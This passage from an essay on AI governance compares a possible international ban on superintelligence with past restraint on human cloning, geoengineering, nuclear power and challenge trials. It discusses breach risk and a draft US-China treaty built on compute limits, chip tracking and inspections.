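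This is the strongest similarity with cloning, since infertile couples also had good alternatives. The comparison is weaker for companies and armies because they compete with one another. A company that stops at a safe level of capability may lose its customers to one that doesn't, whereas a couple that has a child through IVF loses nothing if another couple uses cloning.

#### What helped in the past

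In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas looked for conditions under which people have abandoned promising technologies. Countries found it easier to hold back on their own when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way, when a single institution controlled the technology, or when the public disliked it. Maas judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all, and that the same was true of most features that have helped countries agree on joint bans.

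The revenue figures have strengthened the first part of his judgment since 2022. Control is divided among several American and Chinese companies, so no single institution can stop development. Public dislike is harder to assess. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted developers to wait for proof of safety, yet many people who fear superintelligence use a chatbot every day. People had no similar everyday experience with cloning that might have softened their disgust.

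Rival countries can still reach agreements. The campaigners behind the red lines appeal point out that the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. But neither country had wanted to give AI that control, so they gave up little by agreeing.

### Counting abandoned technologies

Maas and AI Impacts both argue that restraint is more common than people think. Maas's examples include radiological weapons, most of the three dozen or so nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that armies built better than those that were only planned. They may also assume in hindsight that a technology would never have worked, when in fact a government gave it up on principle.

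That warning applies to the explanation that cloning was too difficult. It could be hindsight, and perhaps a determined effort would have succeeded by now. But some of the evidence of difficulty comes from actual attempts. The scientists who cloned monkeys wanted to succeed, and until recently most of the pregnancies failed.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three detailed case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger:

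- Geoengineering might provide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that cost, but scientists and activists have prevented most research.
- Regulation raised the cost of building American nuclear power plants about tenfold.
- Ethics boards rarely allow challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month.

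Challenge trials are the closest of the three to a dignity-based ban, because the volunteers are adults who consent. Even so, researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, so the norm made them rare but did not end them. Nuclear power was slowed, mainly in particular countries. Italy banned reactors, while France built many.

AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness of these cases: society would have gained a great deal from each technology, but it is unclear whether any single company or government could have captured much of that gain. If none could, the temptation to proceed was smaller than the total benefits suggest and easier to resist. A vaccine maker, for instance, would not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier, whereas AI developers already charge for their products.

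Both collections also have a selection problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that someone resisted, and explains that its researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading about related topics. This can prove that restraint happens but not how often, because nobody has counted the comparable technologies that people went on to build. Twenty examples of restraint would be impressive among forty strong temptations but much less so among a thousand. Maas's forgotten cases would raise the true number of examples, but we still wouldn't know how many comparable technologies were built.

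A fairer test would start with a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every technology that lawmakers condemned on moral grounds in a given decade, and track what happened to each technology. That list would include surrogacy and the sale of kidneys as well as human cloning.

The evidence also covers a limited period. In his reply to Barnett, Heninger makes a good case that a long pause need not require a police state. He observes that someone in 1978 would have been astonished at how few nuclear plants Americans would build over the next 45 years, and might have expected a war or a dictatorship to be the cause, but ordinary regulation was enough. He admits, though, that most of his examples have lasted only about 50 years, and that there is much less evidence about a ban meant to last for centuries. He thinks such a ban would require each generation to persuade the next that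 it was worth keeping.

### When one breach is too many

Even if a ban on superintelligence deterred people as well as the bans on cloning have, that might not be enough. If a doctor secretly cloned a child, the state could prosecute the doctor, give the child the same rights as anyone else and keep the ban, which would still prevent other cases. China's ban on gene-edited babies stayed in force after He Jiankui violated it, and bans on organ sales remain in force despite a steady illegal trade.

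A single violation may be enough to defeat a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe. AI Impacts contrasts AI with nuclear waste, where two power plants are about twice as bad as one. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, an AI ban would need a higher level of compliance than would count as a success for nuclear power.

Small risks also add up. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody breaks the ban and builds a superintelligence. The chance of at least one breach over 50 years is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. Over a century it is about 63 percent, though lawmakers would consider this a very good record for a cloning ban.

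A breach would not necessarily be a disaster, because the system might turn out to be controllable or the authorities might find it in time. A ban that failed after 30 years would also have given researchers 30 years to work on safety. A supporter of a moratorium would value that time, but for someone who wants superintelligence never to exist, the ban would only have delayed its creation.

Basing the ban on dignity would not necessarily make exceptions more tolerable. If cloning is wrong, it wrongs one child at a time, so each case a ban prevents is a separate gain. But if the objection to superintelligence is that it would rule people who never chose it, one such system could wrong everybody at once, and a ban with a single exception would fail to achieve its purpose.

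### Chips and inspectors

Bans on superintelligence have one practical advantage over bans on cloning, because violations would be harder to hide. A cloner needs human eggs, skilled staff and equipment that many fertility clinics already own. Developers of the most capable AI need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Lord Markham's claim that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapon is therefore doubtful, at least with current methods.

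The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 relies on this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and both would be free to check compliance for themselves. Verification would work roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence agencies and police locate existing AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption and tips from whistleblowers.
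2. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can smuggle them to a secret site.
3. Owners move large groups of chips to monitored facilities. Outside these, nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors with physical access to the facilities check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later take over some of this work.

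The treaty would make it illegal to use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Developers using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and would be monitored, and those using fewer would be free to proceed. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that limit to train. People could still use models that already existed.

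Aguirre describes a way to check where a chip is. A station sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the station.

Such a treaty would deal with countries that host banned work better than a national law could. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under the treaty, countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. No government has proposed such measures against a country that allows surrogacy.

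The main technical weakness, as with any limit on computation, is that training keeps getting more efficient. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general-purpose models improved at that rate, the computation needed would fall about a hundredfold in five years. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would then take 10²², the threshold below which the treaty requires no monitoring.

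Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as the training itself, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. Research is much harder to police than training, because a researcher can work out a new method without a data centre. Heninger expects progress on training methods to slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talented people leave the field. That is plausible if nearly every country takes part. However, the treaty against biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing such weapons after signing it.

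The draft treaty also has drawbacks that no ban on cloning had. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, hurting financial markets and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.
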